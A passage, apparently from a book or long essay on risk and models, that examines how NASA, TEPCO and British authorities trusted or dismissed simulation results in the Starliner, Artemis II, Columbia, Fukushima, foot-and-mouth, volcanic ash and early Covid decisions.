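In June 2024 two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, flew to the International Space Station in Starliner, a new Boeing capsule. As the capsule approached the station, several of the small thrusters that steer it failed, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. They recovered enough thrusters to dock. The flight was meant to last eight to 14 days, but NASA kept the capsule at the station while engineers tried to work out whether it could bring the crew home.

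The thrusters would have to work again after undocking, to point the capsule in the right direction for its return. Boeing and NASA fired a thruster repeatedly on the ground in New Mexico and found that heat could make a small Teflon seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. But during brief firings in orbit, nearly all the thrusters on the crew's capsule gave close to normal thrust. Nobody knew for certain whether the seals had recovered or would swell again under heavier use.

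Boeing modelled how the thrusters would deteriorate during the return and argued that the capsule was safe for the crew. That August, Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, told reporters that his engineers thought the model's predictions were too uncertain. He later said that if NASA had been able to predict the thrusters' behaviour accurately, it would probably have chosen differently. NASA's engineers refused to base the decision on an inadequately tested model, though they didn't claim to know that the thrusters would fail. They had that choice because the astronauts could come home in another company's capsule.

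Starliner returned empty in September and landed safely. Fortune (2024) reported that Stich called the landing a bullseye, but also that another thruster had failed on the way down and the guidance system had cut out temporarily. The safe landing did not show that the risk had been acceptable, although a crew would probably have survived, as Boeing had predicted. If the chance of losing the capsule had been one in 20, far too high for a crewed flight with an alternative available, it would still have landed safely 19 times out of 20. Wilmore and Williams returned in March 2025.

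NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and a breakdown in culture. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, found the failures in the agency's own decision-making the most troubling. He said that NASA had not known enough about the capsule's systems to certify it with confidence. Central Florida Public Media (2026) reported that the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown nearly two years after the flight. Boeing had therefore used its model to predict a fault that nobody properly understood.

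The report also makes NASA's refusal in August 2024 look less like its normal practice. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. Before the first of these, in 2019, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits they had qualified for, and The Space Review notes that NASA accepted the risk. Aerospace America reports that NASA's strong desire for a second company able to carry astronauts at times overrode technical concerns. NASA demanded better evidence than a model only after the thrusters had failed with people on board.

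### The Artemis II heat shield

Eighteen months later NASA had to decide whether to trust another reassurance, this time without a second capsule as a backup. Its Orion spacecraft had flown around the Moon without a crew in 2022, on the Artemis I mission. Orion's heat shield is five metres across and made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away evenly as the capsule re-enters the atmosphere. On Artemis I, pieces broke off in more than 100 places. The temperature inside stayed normal, and NASA said that a crew would have been safe.

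NASA concluded that gas had formed inside the Avcoat and could not escape, so pressure built up and cracked the material. Parts of the shield porous enough to let the gas out had not cracked. Orion's route also contributed to the damage. The capsule made a "skip" entry, in which it dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then came down for good, and heat kept producing gas between the two dips. The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) quotes Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, on the "little links in the error chain" that led to the damage.

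One of those links was that ground tests before the flight had used fiercer heat than the capsule met during much of its return. Fierce heat quickly turns the surface of Avcoat into porous char that lets gas out. Milder heat still produced gas but didn't make the char porous enough for it to escape. The tests were too severe to reproduce these dangerous conditions, although engineers usually regard a harsher test as a cautious one.

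The next capsule, for Artemis II, already had its shield attached, and that shield was even less porous. Replacing it would have delayed a programme that was years behind schedule. NASA kept it and planned a shorter skip, so that Orion would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, told Krishna (2026, *Artemis II's last test*) to expect some loss of char, but less than on Artemis I.

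Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and specialist in heat shields, thought NASA should not put people on the flight. In January 2026 Isaacman invited him to a meeting with the engineers, though by Camarda's account the decision was already final. He mainly criticised the Crack Indicator Tool, a program the engineers used to predict when Avcoat would crack. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda (2026) describes it as a simple model tuned to flat samples 10 to 15 centimetres across. It considers heat flowing in one direction through a small piece of material and leaves out vibration, the force of the air and the curve of a full-sized shield.

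More seriously, the tool estimates when a crack will start but not how it will grow, and Artemis I lost pieces of its shield because cracks grew. Camarda added that some parts of a single Avcoat block can let gas through 1,000 to 10,000 times more easily than others, which makes the pressure very hard to predict. NASA also ran the analysis many times with varied inputs to estimate the risk, but Camarda objected that this could not correct for a mechanism missing from the tool. The dam's 1,000 runs had the same weakness. He compared the tool to a booster-joint model that engineers had relied on before the loss of *Challenger*, and NASA's handling of the problem to its conduct before the loss of *Columbia*.

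He objected to the new route because a chart in one of NASA's reports showed that 40 to 45% of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first dip, before the skip could have had any effect. If so, changing the skip would do little to prevent the damage. He conceded that he had no better tool. A retired NASA researcher had volunteered to build a fuller simulation, but admitted that it could not predict the loss of pieces either.

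Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, served on the independent team that reviewed the damage and also had serious doubts until the January meeting changed his mind. He accepted that the tool could not predict how cracks would grow, but Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that he was impressed that its predictions matched laboratory tests and reproduced the conditions that had cracked the shield on Artemis I. Reproducing those conditions is weaker evidence than a forecast would be, because the engineers already knew where and when the shield had cracked.

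Olivas had a better reason for confidence that did not depend on the tool. Engineers had also asked what would happen if they were wrong and the shield lost whole sections. A thick composite structure lies beneath the Avcoat. Moon Monday (2026) quotes the journalist Eric Berger, who attended the meeting, as saying that engineers heated this material for periods from ten seconds up to ten minutes, which is longer than a real return would heat it. They found that the structure would stay solid and the crew would survive. Krishna reports that this worst-case analysis convinced Olivas.

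The heating test gave NASA a second line of argument, as the physicists had for the particle collider. Camarda was not persuaded and called the test a "Hail Mary". It shared a limitation with the tool, since engineers had heated the material on the ground and not flown a capsule with a hole in its shield. The two were therefore not fully independent, but an error in both was still less likely than an error in the tool.

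Experts who knew the same facts gave quite different estimates of the danger. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, did not fear for the crew but called the risk moderate rather than low. In Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer outside NASA, put the chance of the shield failing at between one in five and one in 50. Pope and Camarda both thought the astronauts would probably come home safely, but objected that this wasn't certain enough to justify the flight.

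Isaacman backed the engineers, and Artemis II took off on 1 April 2026 with four people on board and splashed down on 10 April. NASA (2026) soon reported much less char loss than on Artemis I, in both the number and size of pieces. The full count came in October. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), engineers found nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and NASA credited the new route.

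### What one safe landing shows

The count is good evidence about the route. If the new path had left the first dip's damage unchanged, Camarda's 40 to 45% would have meant about 41 to 46 spots. That estimate is rough because his percentage covered only the larger pieces, but nine is far below it. Blocks of Avcoat vary, so some of the difference may be luck. But the second shield was less porous than the first, which by everyone's account should have made it crack more. Camarda's claim that a new path would change little now looks wrong.

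The landing also confirmed NASA's forecast that the shield would have few cracks, the first time its analysis had correctly predicted a result that nobody knew beforehand. But with so few cracks, the flight could not show whether the engineers understood how cracks grow. It also did not test the structure underneath, because the shield never failed badly enough to expose it. Camarda may still be right about what the tools could not do on both points.

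The crew's survival is much weaker evidence than the count. Suppose that before the flight someone thought the chance of disaster was equally likely to be one in five, Pope's worst figure, or one in 1,000. A safe return is 80% likely in the first case and 99.9% likely in the second. After seeing one, they should lower the probability of the one-in-five figure from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.999), or about 44%. It would take ten safe returns in a row to bring it down to 10%. If they were instead comparing Pope's lower figure of one in 50 with one in 1,000, a single safe return would lower the probability of the one-in-50 figure only from 50% to 49.5%. Even a long run of safe flights can end in disaster, as the space shuttle's did when *Challenger* broke up after 24 safe flights.

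Camarda told Wattles before the landing that he most feared a safe flight, because NASA's leaders would take it as proof that they made decisions well. Olivas disagreed with him about the launch but shared this concern. He said that people sometimes get lucky and then convince themselves that they are better than they are.

Whether the decision was right depends on what NASA knew in January 2026 and what the alternatives would have involved. The critics' best alternative was to fly the new route first without a crew. That would have produced the same nine spots and the same successful forecast without risking anyone's life. It would also have used up a rocket and capsule that NASA's inspector general had priced at about $4 billion a launch, and delayed the programme by years. For Starliner, the cautious choice had meant a longer stay in orbit and two seats on a capsule that was already flying.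 Someone who put the risk at one in 50 could reasonably have paid for the extra Artemis flight, and someone who trusted the structural analysis could reasonably have refused. The safe landing doesn't show which of them judged the risk better.

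## What happens when experts dismiss a simulation's warning?

At Vajont and off Newfoundland, people relied on reassuring model results. Experts can also make the opposite mistake and explain away alarming ones. NASA's engineers had an alarming result in January 2003, two weeks before they lost the space shuttle *Columbia*. The owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant had one in 2008, three years before a tsunami flooded the site.

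### The foam that hit *Columbia*

*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003 with seven people on board. About 82 seconds later, a block of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing at some 500 miles an hour. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the point of impact. The foam could have hit either the fragile tiles that protected the underside of the wing from the heat of re-entry or the tougher panels of reinforced carbon that protected its front edge.

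Over the weekend, a Boeing engineer estimated the damage to the tiles with a formula called Crater. He had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Engineers had devised the original formula in 1966 for tiny meteoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft, and others later adapted it to shuttle tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives it as

depth of hole = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

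L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is its speed into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiments, so Crater was closer to a statistical prediction rule than to a simulation of how a tile breaks, and its predictions depended on those experiments. For debris of a given shape, the predicted depth of the damage is proportional to the diameter.

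The largest piece of debris in those tests had a volume of 3 cubic inches, slightly more than a golf ball. The board's best estimate for *Columbia*'s foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large.

| | Range of the tests or formula | *Columbia*'s foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length ÷ diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
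| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam's size made this strike unusual. The testers had also aimed at single tiles, whereas a block this big could hit several at once. But the foam's shape, density and speed were all within the tested range, so someone checking the inputs one by one might have thought the analysis was mostly in order.

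Crater predicted a hole more than three inches deep in places where the shuttle's tile was less than two inches thick, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*. If the prediction was right, hot gas could reach the aluminium frame during re-entry and burn through it.

The engineers had two reasons for not believing Crater's prediction. In the tests with small debris, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the debris made. It also did not account for the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the outside. They concluded that the foam had not got through.

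Both facts were correct, but the first was weak evidence about a block of this size. Suppose a formula predicts that debris makes a hole as deep as the debris is wide, but the true depth in inches is a fifth of the width squared. For debris 1 and 2 inches wide, the formula predicts depths of 1 and 2 inches, while the true depths are 0.2 and 0.8. Tests at those sizes would make the formula look cautious. But for debris 6 inches wide, it underestimates the depth, predicting 6 inches when the true depth is 7.2.

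Nobody knew whether real foam behaved like this, and Crater might have exaggerated even more for large debris. A model that overstates damage within its validated range may not do so outside it. Even within that range, the evidence was weak. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford engineer who had studied the risk from damaged tiles, told the Los Angeles Times that Boeing had judged Crater conservative from very few samples.

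The second reason was better, because the engineers knew which way the dense layer missing from the simulation would change the result. But they didn't know by how much, and nobody had calculated or tested whether that layer could stop such a large block.

For the front edge of the wing, the engineers used a similar formula that others had tuned in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch across. It predicted that ice would penetrate the edge at any angle above 15 degrees. In one scenario, the foam hit at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees, which was just enough to rule out penetration in that scenario. Some were uncomfortable with this judgement, but nobody analysed the front edge further.

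On 1 February, *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere with a hole in the front edge of its left wing and broke up, killing everyone on board. Investigators later fired foam at wing panels in tests, causing damage that ranged from cracks to a 16-by-17-inch hole, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. The accident therefore confirmed the second formula's warning about the front edge. It did not show that Crater was right about the tiles, and the engineers may have been correct to think that Crater exaggerated.

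### Three requests for a photograph

Since neither the formulas nor the engineers' judgement had been tested on such a large piece of foam, the sensible response was to look at the wing. Military telescopes or satellites might have been able to photograph it in orbit, and NASA and contractor staff asked for pictures three times. The head of the group reviewing the launch film asked on 17 January. On 21 January a manager at a NASA contractor asked on behalf of his engineers, and Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, made a separate request.

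On the morning of 22 January the military began looking into the request for pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them, but she never asked the engineers analysing the strike. None of the colleagues she asked had one, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

Turning the shuttle for a photograph would have interrupted its science experiments. Managers also thought that nobody could repair any damage the pictures revealed and that the pictures would be poor, though nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures were. A contractor's manager said that NASA would request them only for a "mandatory need". The engineers couldn't show such a need without a reliable estimate of the damage, which required the pictures.

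On 24 January the engineers presented their analysis to Don McCormack, a manager who reported to Ham's team. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside the range it had been tested for. An hour later McCormack summarised their work for Ham's team without the charts. He called Crater the official tool and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris, but didn't say that the engineers had used Crater outside its tested range. Nobody asked a technical question. The standard NASA wrote after the accident requires analysts to state alongside a result that the model was used outside its tested range.

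The managers were confident because foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures, and every shuttle had survived it. NASA knew of four earlier flights that had lost large pieces from the same part of the tank, and the board found two more. But even if one such loss in ten were fatal, there would be a 53% chance that none of the six would be fatal.

Ham and her colleagues also relied on Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist who expected nothing worse than some repairs after landing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that he was not an expert on the carbon panels that covered the front edge of the wing. Like a simulation, an expert can have a validated range, and nobody checked whether Schomburg's included those panels.

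Flight director Steve Stich passed the experts' view on to the crew, writing that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Two decades later, as a manager, he explained NASA's doubts about Boeing's Starliner model.

The board asked NASA to work out whether knowing about the damage could have saved *Columbia*'s crew. The astronauts could have stayed in orbit until 15 February by resting to reduce the carbon dioxide they breathed out. Staff working around the clock could have had another shuttle, *Atlantis*, ready by 10 February, though its crew would have faced the same danger from foam. A rescue was conceivable if managers had been certain of the damage before 22 January. The first request for pictures came early enough for that, but by the time of the request that NASA cancelled, there was almost no time left.

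### A tsunami estimate for Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The main buildings of the plant's oldest reactors were about 10 metres above sea level, and in 2002 TEPCO checked the plant against a 5.7-metre tsunami.

In July 2002 the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term earthquake assessment. The Headquarters concluded that a large, tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the deep-sea trench off north-eastern Japan, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded.

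To estimate how high a tsunami could reach at the Fukushima plant, engineers at a TEPCO subsidiary took a model of the 1896 earthquake, which had caused a huge tsunami further north. They placed it off Fukushima and simulated how the water would travel to the plant. In March 2008 they got a maximum height of 15.7 metres. The argument that followed was mostly about whether such an earthquake could happen there at all, which rerunning the wave simulation could not settle.

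TEPCO considered building sea walls, but in July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of its nuclear division, instead asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the tsunami estimate. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, agreed the next month. In February 2009 the company's chairman and president attended a meeting where someone raised the possibility of a tsunami of about 14 metres. Prosecutors later alleged that TEPCO executives had delayed to save money. The executives said that nobody could have predicted the tsunami.

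On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of up to about 15 metres into the plant. The water disabled the emergency generators, the cooling failed and three reactors melted down. The earthquake was far larger than the simulated one, so the close match in tsunami height was partly luck and is not a good reason to think TEPCO should have trusted the figure more in 2008.

### The courts disagree

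In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion according to Fortune (2022), in a case brought by shareholders. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* sets out the court's reasoning. The court found the 2002 assessment and the 15.7-metre estimate credible because leading researchers had written the assessment. It held that operators had to guard against even a remote possibility of a nuclear accident, since one could ruin the country. It considered it extremely irrational to delay defences while engineers reviewed the estimate.

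The court also found that TEPCO could have made the main buildings and equipment rooms watertight in about two years. If work had started in July 2008, it would have finished about eight months before the tsunami, and a start in February 2009 would have meant finishing only a month before.

The criminal courts took the opposite view of the same evidence. A citizens' panel had forced the prosecution of three executives over the deaths of 44 elderly patients during or after the evacuation. In January 2023 the Tokyo High Court upheld their acquittals. According to AP, the court said the tsunami prediction was not reliable and called the argument about waterproofing an "afterthought". Newsday reports that the Supreme Court agreed in March 2025 that the 2002 assessment had not been reliable enough to make the tsunami foreseeable. That ruling made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final, the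 third defendant having died.

In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court also overturned the 13-trillion-yen order. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court found the predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. TEPCO itself still owes compensation to people who had to leave their homes. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that in January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine evacuees' suits, in which lower courts had ordered the company, but not the government, to pay.

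The judges disagreed about how much scientific support a warning needs before ignoring it becomes a breach of duty. The higher standard of proof in criminal cases can't explain the whole disagreement, because both rulings in the shareholders' case were civil. In a separate case in June 2022, the Supreme Court accepted that the experts' predictions were credible but still held that the disaster was unforeseeable, according to AP.

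Official inquiries focused more on the company and its regulators. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the accident was a "manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* contrasts this conclusion with the 2025 judgment. The two are compatible, because an organisation can handle a risk badly without any of its executives being legally liable.

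The acquittals do not show that TEPCO was right to wait. The courts had to decide whether the executives should be punished or made to pay damages for not acting on the estimate. In 2008 the company had to decide whether a precaution, such as a watertight door, was worth its cost. Where the possible loss is enormous, even an estimate too doubtful to convict anyone for ignoring it may pass the cost-loss threshold and justify the precaution.

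### Checking a warning and waiting for the answer

NASA's managers refused a check that would have taken some time away from experiments and might have given an answer within days. TEPCO's managers did ask for a check, and a review by outside engineers is a reasonable response to a disputed estimate. But the plant kept running without new defences, and nobody knew how soon a tsunami might come. It came 32 months after Muto's decision. Asking for more evidence is safe only if the answer is likely to arrive before the disaster, or if something protects people in the meantime.

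In both organisations, the people who feared a disaster had to prove their case. NASA's usual rule is that engineers must show a flight is safe, but the board found that NASA had reversed it. Suppose the engineers had put the chance of fatal damage at 5%. Under the usual rule, that is far too high, and managers would have to investigate. If engineers must instead prove that the flight is dangerous, a 5% chance is not nearly enough, so the mission would continue. At Fukushima, Muto's decision meant the plant would stay as it was unless the review supported the estimate. The district court would have put the burden on the operator.

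Both warnings are famous because disasters followed, so they can't show how often a dismissed warning comes true. Crater had a record of false alarms, and an organisation that stopped work for every alarming result would get little done. Cheap precautions are therefore valuable, because people can take them before they know whether a model is right.

*Columbia*'s crew could have rested to save air while managers waited for pictures, and technicians could have begun preparing *Atlantis*. The engineers found no return path that would have greatly reduced the heating near the damage, so these steps would mainly have given NASA more time. NASA's engineers prepared better for Artemis II by testing what would happen if their heat-shield analysis was wrong.

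According to AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025), the shareholders argued that TEPCO could have put an emergency power source at Fukushima on higher ground. That or watertight rooms would have helped in a flood from any cause, whether or not the 2002 assessment was right. Such measures are easier to think of after an accident, as the High Court's word "afterthought" implies, but the district court noted that parts of the Fukushima plant already had watertight rooms, as did other companies' plants. TEPCO could have extended them to the emergency generators while the civil engineers were still reviewing the estimate.

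## What happens when governments act on a simulation's warning?

NASA's managers set a warning aside, and TEPCO's sent theirs for review. Governments have also taken drastic action on a model's warning. If the precaution works, the disaster never happens, so it is hard to prove that the precaution was needed. Britain killed millions of farm animals in 2001 and shut much of its economy in 2020, in both cases partly because of epidemic models. In April 2010, much of Europe grounded its aircraft because a model showed volcanic ash overhead.

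### Foot-and-mouth disease, 2001

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. According to Thrusfield, in *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making*, the British epidemic started on a pig farm, probably with illegally imported meat, and it had spread widely through sheep markets before anyone identified the first case. The traditional remedy is to stop farmers moving livestock and quickly kill every susceptible animal on an infected farm. Kahn (2009), in *Modeling disease spread*, calls the first efforts sluggish at best. The government turned to an ad hoc group of mathematical modellers, and in late March it adopted the policy their models favoured. Vets now had to kill the susceptible animals on an infected farm within 24 hours and those on all neighbouring farms within 48, even if the neighbours' animals looked healthy.

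Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, describe a later version of one of the models. It gives every livestock farm in Britain a place on the map and a number of cattle and sheep. The rate at which infected farm A infects healthy farm B is

rate = susceptibility of B × infectiousness of A × K(distance)

A farm with more animals is more susceptible and more infectious, but doubling the number of animals less than doubles either. With the values for Cumbria, a badly hit county, a farm with 100 cattle catches the disease at about 11 times the rate of a farm with 500 sheep. K shrinks as the distance between farms grows, and the modellers estimated it from vets' tracing of real infections. The simulation uses random numbers to determine which farms catch the disease, so every run produces a different epidemic.

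K is largest at short range, so many of the simulated infections pass between neighbours. An infected farm can also spread the virus before anyone notices, so killing its animals may come too late to protect the farm next door. Suppose each infected farm infects 1.5 others on average, and three in five of those are neighbours. If vets reach three in five of the infected neighbours before those farms pass the virus on, they remove 36% of the spread. Each infected farm then leads to only 1.5 × 0.64 = 0.96 others that can spread the virus, so the epidemic shrinks.

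By the end of the epidemic, vets had culled the livestock on all or part of about four other farms for each one they diagnosed as infected, according to Tildesley and colleagues.

| Reason for the slaughter | Farms |
|---|---|
| Diagnosed as infected | 2,026 |
| Next to an infected farm | 3,619 |
| Sheep within 3 km of an infected farm (parts of Cumbria and southern Scotland) | 2,980 |
| Other suspected links to an infected farm | 1,423 |
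| Local culls | 280 |

Even the first row is uncertain. Laboratories tested samples from 1,720 of the 2,026 farms and confirmed infection in 1,320 of them.

Records show that about 4.2 million animals, mostly sheep, were killed to control the disease. Another 2.3 million were killed in a welfare scheme because the ban on moving livestock had left farmers unable to look after them. Kahn attributes nearly six million deaths to the neighbouring-farm policy, but she seems to count both groups. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) puts the total at about ten million. Official counts left out many lambs and calves that died with their mothers, which may explain part of the gap.

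Many vets thought most of this slaughter unnecessary. Kitching and colleagues blamed "unvalidated predictive models" and scientific opportunism. *Destructive tension* (Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, 2011) argues that the movement ban and the slaughter on infected farms had brought the spread under control seven days before the neighbouring-farm cull began. It says the modellers used data from dissimilar epidemics, inaccurate livestock population figures, and highly improbable assumptions about when infected herds give off virus and how much. Michael Thrusfield co-wrote both papers, so their verdicts are not independent.

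Even if Mansley and colleagues have the date right, the cull may still have been worthwhile. If the traditional measures had already cut the spread to 0.9 new farms for each infected one, an epidemic starting from 100 infected farms would take 1,000 farms in total before it died out. The neighbouring-farm cull would lower the spread to 0.58, and about 236 farms would catch the disease and have the chance to spread it. Vets would also kill the animals on 1.8 neighbouring farms for each of those, the ratio in the table, bringing the total loss to about 660 farms. But if the traditional measures had cut the spread to 0.7, the epidemic would take 333 farms without the cull and about 507 with it. On these invented figures, the cull saves farms only if the spread was still above about 0.83, so its value depends largely on how fast the epidemic was already shrinking. A longer epidemic would also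 have meant a longer movement ban and more animals in the welfare scheme.

The modellers' first defence was that three different models had agreed. Matt Keeling, who built one of them, reviewed all three in *Models of foot-and-mouth disease* (2005). One tracked the numbers of infected farms and pairs of farms without including their locations, Keeling's included each farm's location, and the third also simulated particular routes of infection, such as markets and vehicles. But all three teams relied on much the same data from the first weeks of the outbreak, and agreement between models can't reveal an error they share.

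Their second defence compared a model with what happened. Tildesley and colleagues, who included Keeling, tuned their model to regional totals and then checked it against the outcomes of individual farms, which they had not used for tuning. The model gave the right final status for 92% of farms. However, 95% of farms escaped both infection and slaughter, so predicting that outcome for every farm would have been right more often.

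A more useful test is how many of the infected farms the model identified. It found only 12%, though that is about eleven times better than picking farms at random. When Tildesley and colleagues used one run of the model to predict another, it still identified only 13.5%. Chance plays such a large part in an epidemic that even a perfect model could not have identified most of the farms. The model predicted the real epidemic nearly as well as it predicted its own runs, which is good evidence that it represented the spread of infection realistically.

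The model was worse at predicting which farms would be culled. Over a two-week period, one run could predict more than 60% of the farms culled in another run, but only about 20 to 25% of those culled in reality. Vets and officials had decided case by case, while the model followed a fixed rule, so the policy Britain carried out was not quite the one the modellers had simulated.

None of this tests the prediction that mattered in March 2001, which was what would happen without the neighbouring-farm cull. Tildesley and colleagues tuned their model to an epidemic in which the cull took place, and a version with less spread between neighbours and a less effective cull might have fitted the same totals.

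Other evidence could help to decide between the two accounts. Mansley and colleagues report that tests on sheep killed in the 3-kilometre cull found infection in only one flock, which is strong evidence against that part of the slaughter. Similar tests on all the neighbouring farms would have shown how many had caught the virus, but vets took samples from only some of them. Comparing districts that carried out the cull strictly with those that did not is also difficult, because vets in Cumbria used their judgement about which neighbours to spare and presumably spared the ones that looked safest.

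The best new evidence came from an experiment in which Bryan Charleston, Bartlomiej Bankowski and colleagues, including one of the 2001 modellers, exposed healthy cattle to infected ones at different stages of the disease (*Relationship Between Clinical Signs and Transmission of an Infectious Disease and the Implications for Control*, 2011). Infected cattle became infectious, on average, about half a day after they first showed signs, and stayed infectious for less than two days. This supports the vets' complaint about the models' assumptions, because it suggests that prompt slaughter on infected farms could prevent much of the spread. But a farmer may miss the first sick cow in a large herd, and sheep often show few signs. The experiment makes the neighbouring-farm cull look less necessary than it did in 2001, but it doesn't show how many farms would have caught the disease without it.

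### Volcanic ash, 2010

The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull threw up a huge cloud of ash on 14 April 2010. British airspace was closed to normal traffic from noon the next day until 10 p.m. on 20 April, according to AIN (2010), an aviation news service. Most of Europe's major airports shut too.

The Met Office, Britain's weather service, forecasts the movement of ash for north-west Europe. Its dispersion model releases imaginary particles above the volcano, carries them along on the forecast winds and lets the heavier ones fall out, producing a map of where ash will be. Closing the airspace also required a rule about how much ash is dangerous. The worldwide guidance at the time was to avoid ash "regardless of ash concentration", according to *A history of ash and aviation* by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's air-safety regulator. In a statement during the closure, CAA (2010)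 explained that the engine makers' own guidance allowed no exposure to ash.

Most eruptions affect quiet airspace, where pilots can follow that rule by flying around the cloud. In the terms of the cost-loss rule, the precaution had cost so little that nobody had needed to work out how dangerous thin ash was. In April 2010 the wind spread thin ash over some of the busiest airspace in the world, and pilots could not fly around it. According to the CAA's *Report of Proceedings* (2010), the closure cancelled more than 100,000 flights, disrupted about 10 million passengers and cost airlines, airports and other aviation businesses about €2 billion.

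The airlines publicly attacked the model, but the figures show that the limit made more difference.

| | Micrograms of ash per cubic metre of air |
|---|---|
| Limit before 20 April | 0 |
| UK airspace, early estimate from measurements | About 100 |
| Highest level over Europe that spring | About 300 |
| New limit | 2,000 |
| Earlier dangerous encounters with ash | 2,000,000 |

The early estimate of 100 micrograms was above the old limit of zero but below the new limit, so airspace that was closed under the old rule could open under the new one. Even if the true level had been ten times higher than estimated, the decision under either rule would have been the same. With a limit of zero, even a perfect model would have closed much of the same airspace. The early estimate and the new limit come from BBC News (2010), and the figures for the spring's highest level and the earlier encounters come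 from a specialist quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

Regulators and engine makers changed the limit in less than a week. Crews flew test flights, and engineers examined the engines closely before and after each one to see whether damage increased with ash density. Meanwhile, hundreds of experts spent five days on conference calls, according to the CAA. On 20 April the manufacturers agreed on a position, the regulator raised the limit, and the Met Office (2010) announced that it would forecast ash in line with the new engine tolerance.

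The test flights were modest evidence of safety. Even if ash damaged one flight in ten, there would be about a 4% chance of 30 flights in a row escaping damage. Inspecting the engines was more informative than counting safe landings, because it could reveal wear long before an engine failed. But a few days of flying in thin ash can't show what months of it would do. Regulators have since kept some caution at higher concentrations. The CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace* requires airlines to have an approved safety case to fly through ash between 2,000 and 4,000 micrograms per cubic metre.

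The new rule also made forecasting harder. Under a zero limit, forecasters only had to predict the edges of the cloud. With a limit of 2,000 micrograms, they also had to predict its density, which depends on how much ash the volcano is producing. Volcanologists often estimate that from the height of the plume, and the amount rises with roughly the fourth power of the height. On 20 April the Met Office put the plume at 4 to 5 kilometres. If those are heights above the crater, the higher figure implies (5/4)⁴, or about 2.4 times as much ash as the lower one. Regulators at first dealt with such uncertainty by adding a 60-mile buffer around the densest ash, but they dropped the buffer on 11 May.

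Closing the airspace was defensible on the first day. Ash had stopped jet engines in flight before, the only agreed limit was zero, and the engine makers stood by that limit. Having no better limit ready is much harder to defend. In 2009, the British government had dropped volcanic eruptions from its assessment of major risks despite a warning, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*. The test flights and conference calls could have taken place years earlier, when a week's delay would have done no harm.

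### Report 9 and the first lockdown

Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London had led one of the three modelling teams during the foot-and-mouth epidemic. In early 2020 his group was among several modelling the new coronavirus for the British government. On 10 March he emailed an Imperial paper on the timing of restrictions to Ben Warner, an adviser in the prime minister's office, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry hearing transcript *22 November 2023* (2023). Six days later Imperial published the projections that became known as Report 9.

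The team adapted a simulation it had built for influenza, in which people live in households and meet others at school, at work and in the wider community. The team assumed that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. It assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, 4.4% would need a hospital bed, and 30% of those in hospital would need critical care. The simulated effects of each policy also depended on guesses about how many people would comply. For example, the team assumed that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate themselves and half of households would follow quarantine rules.

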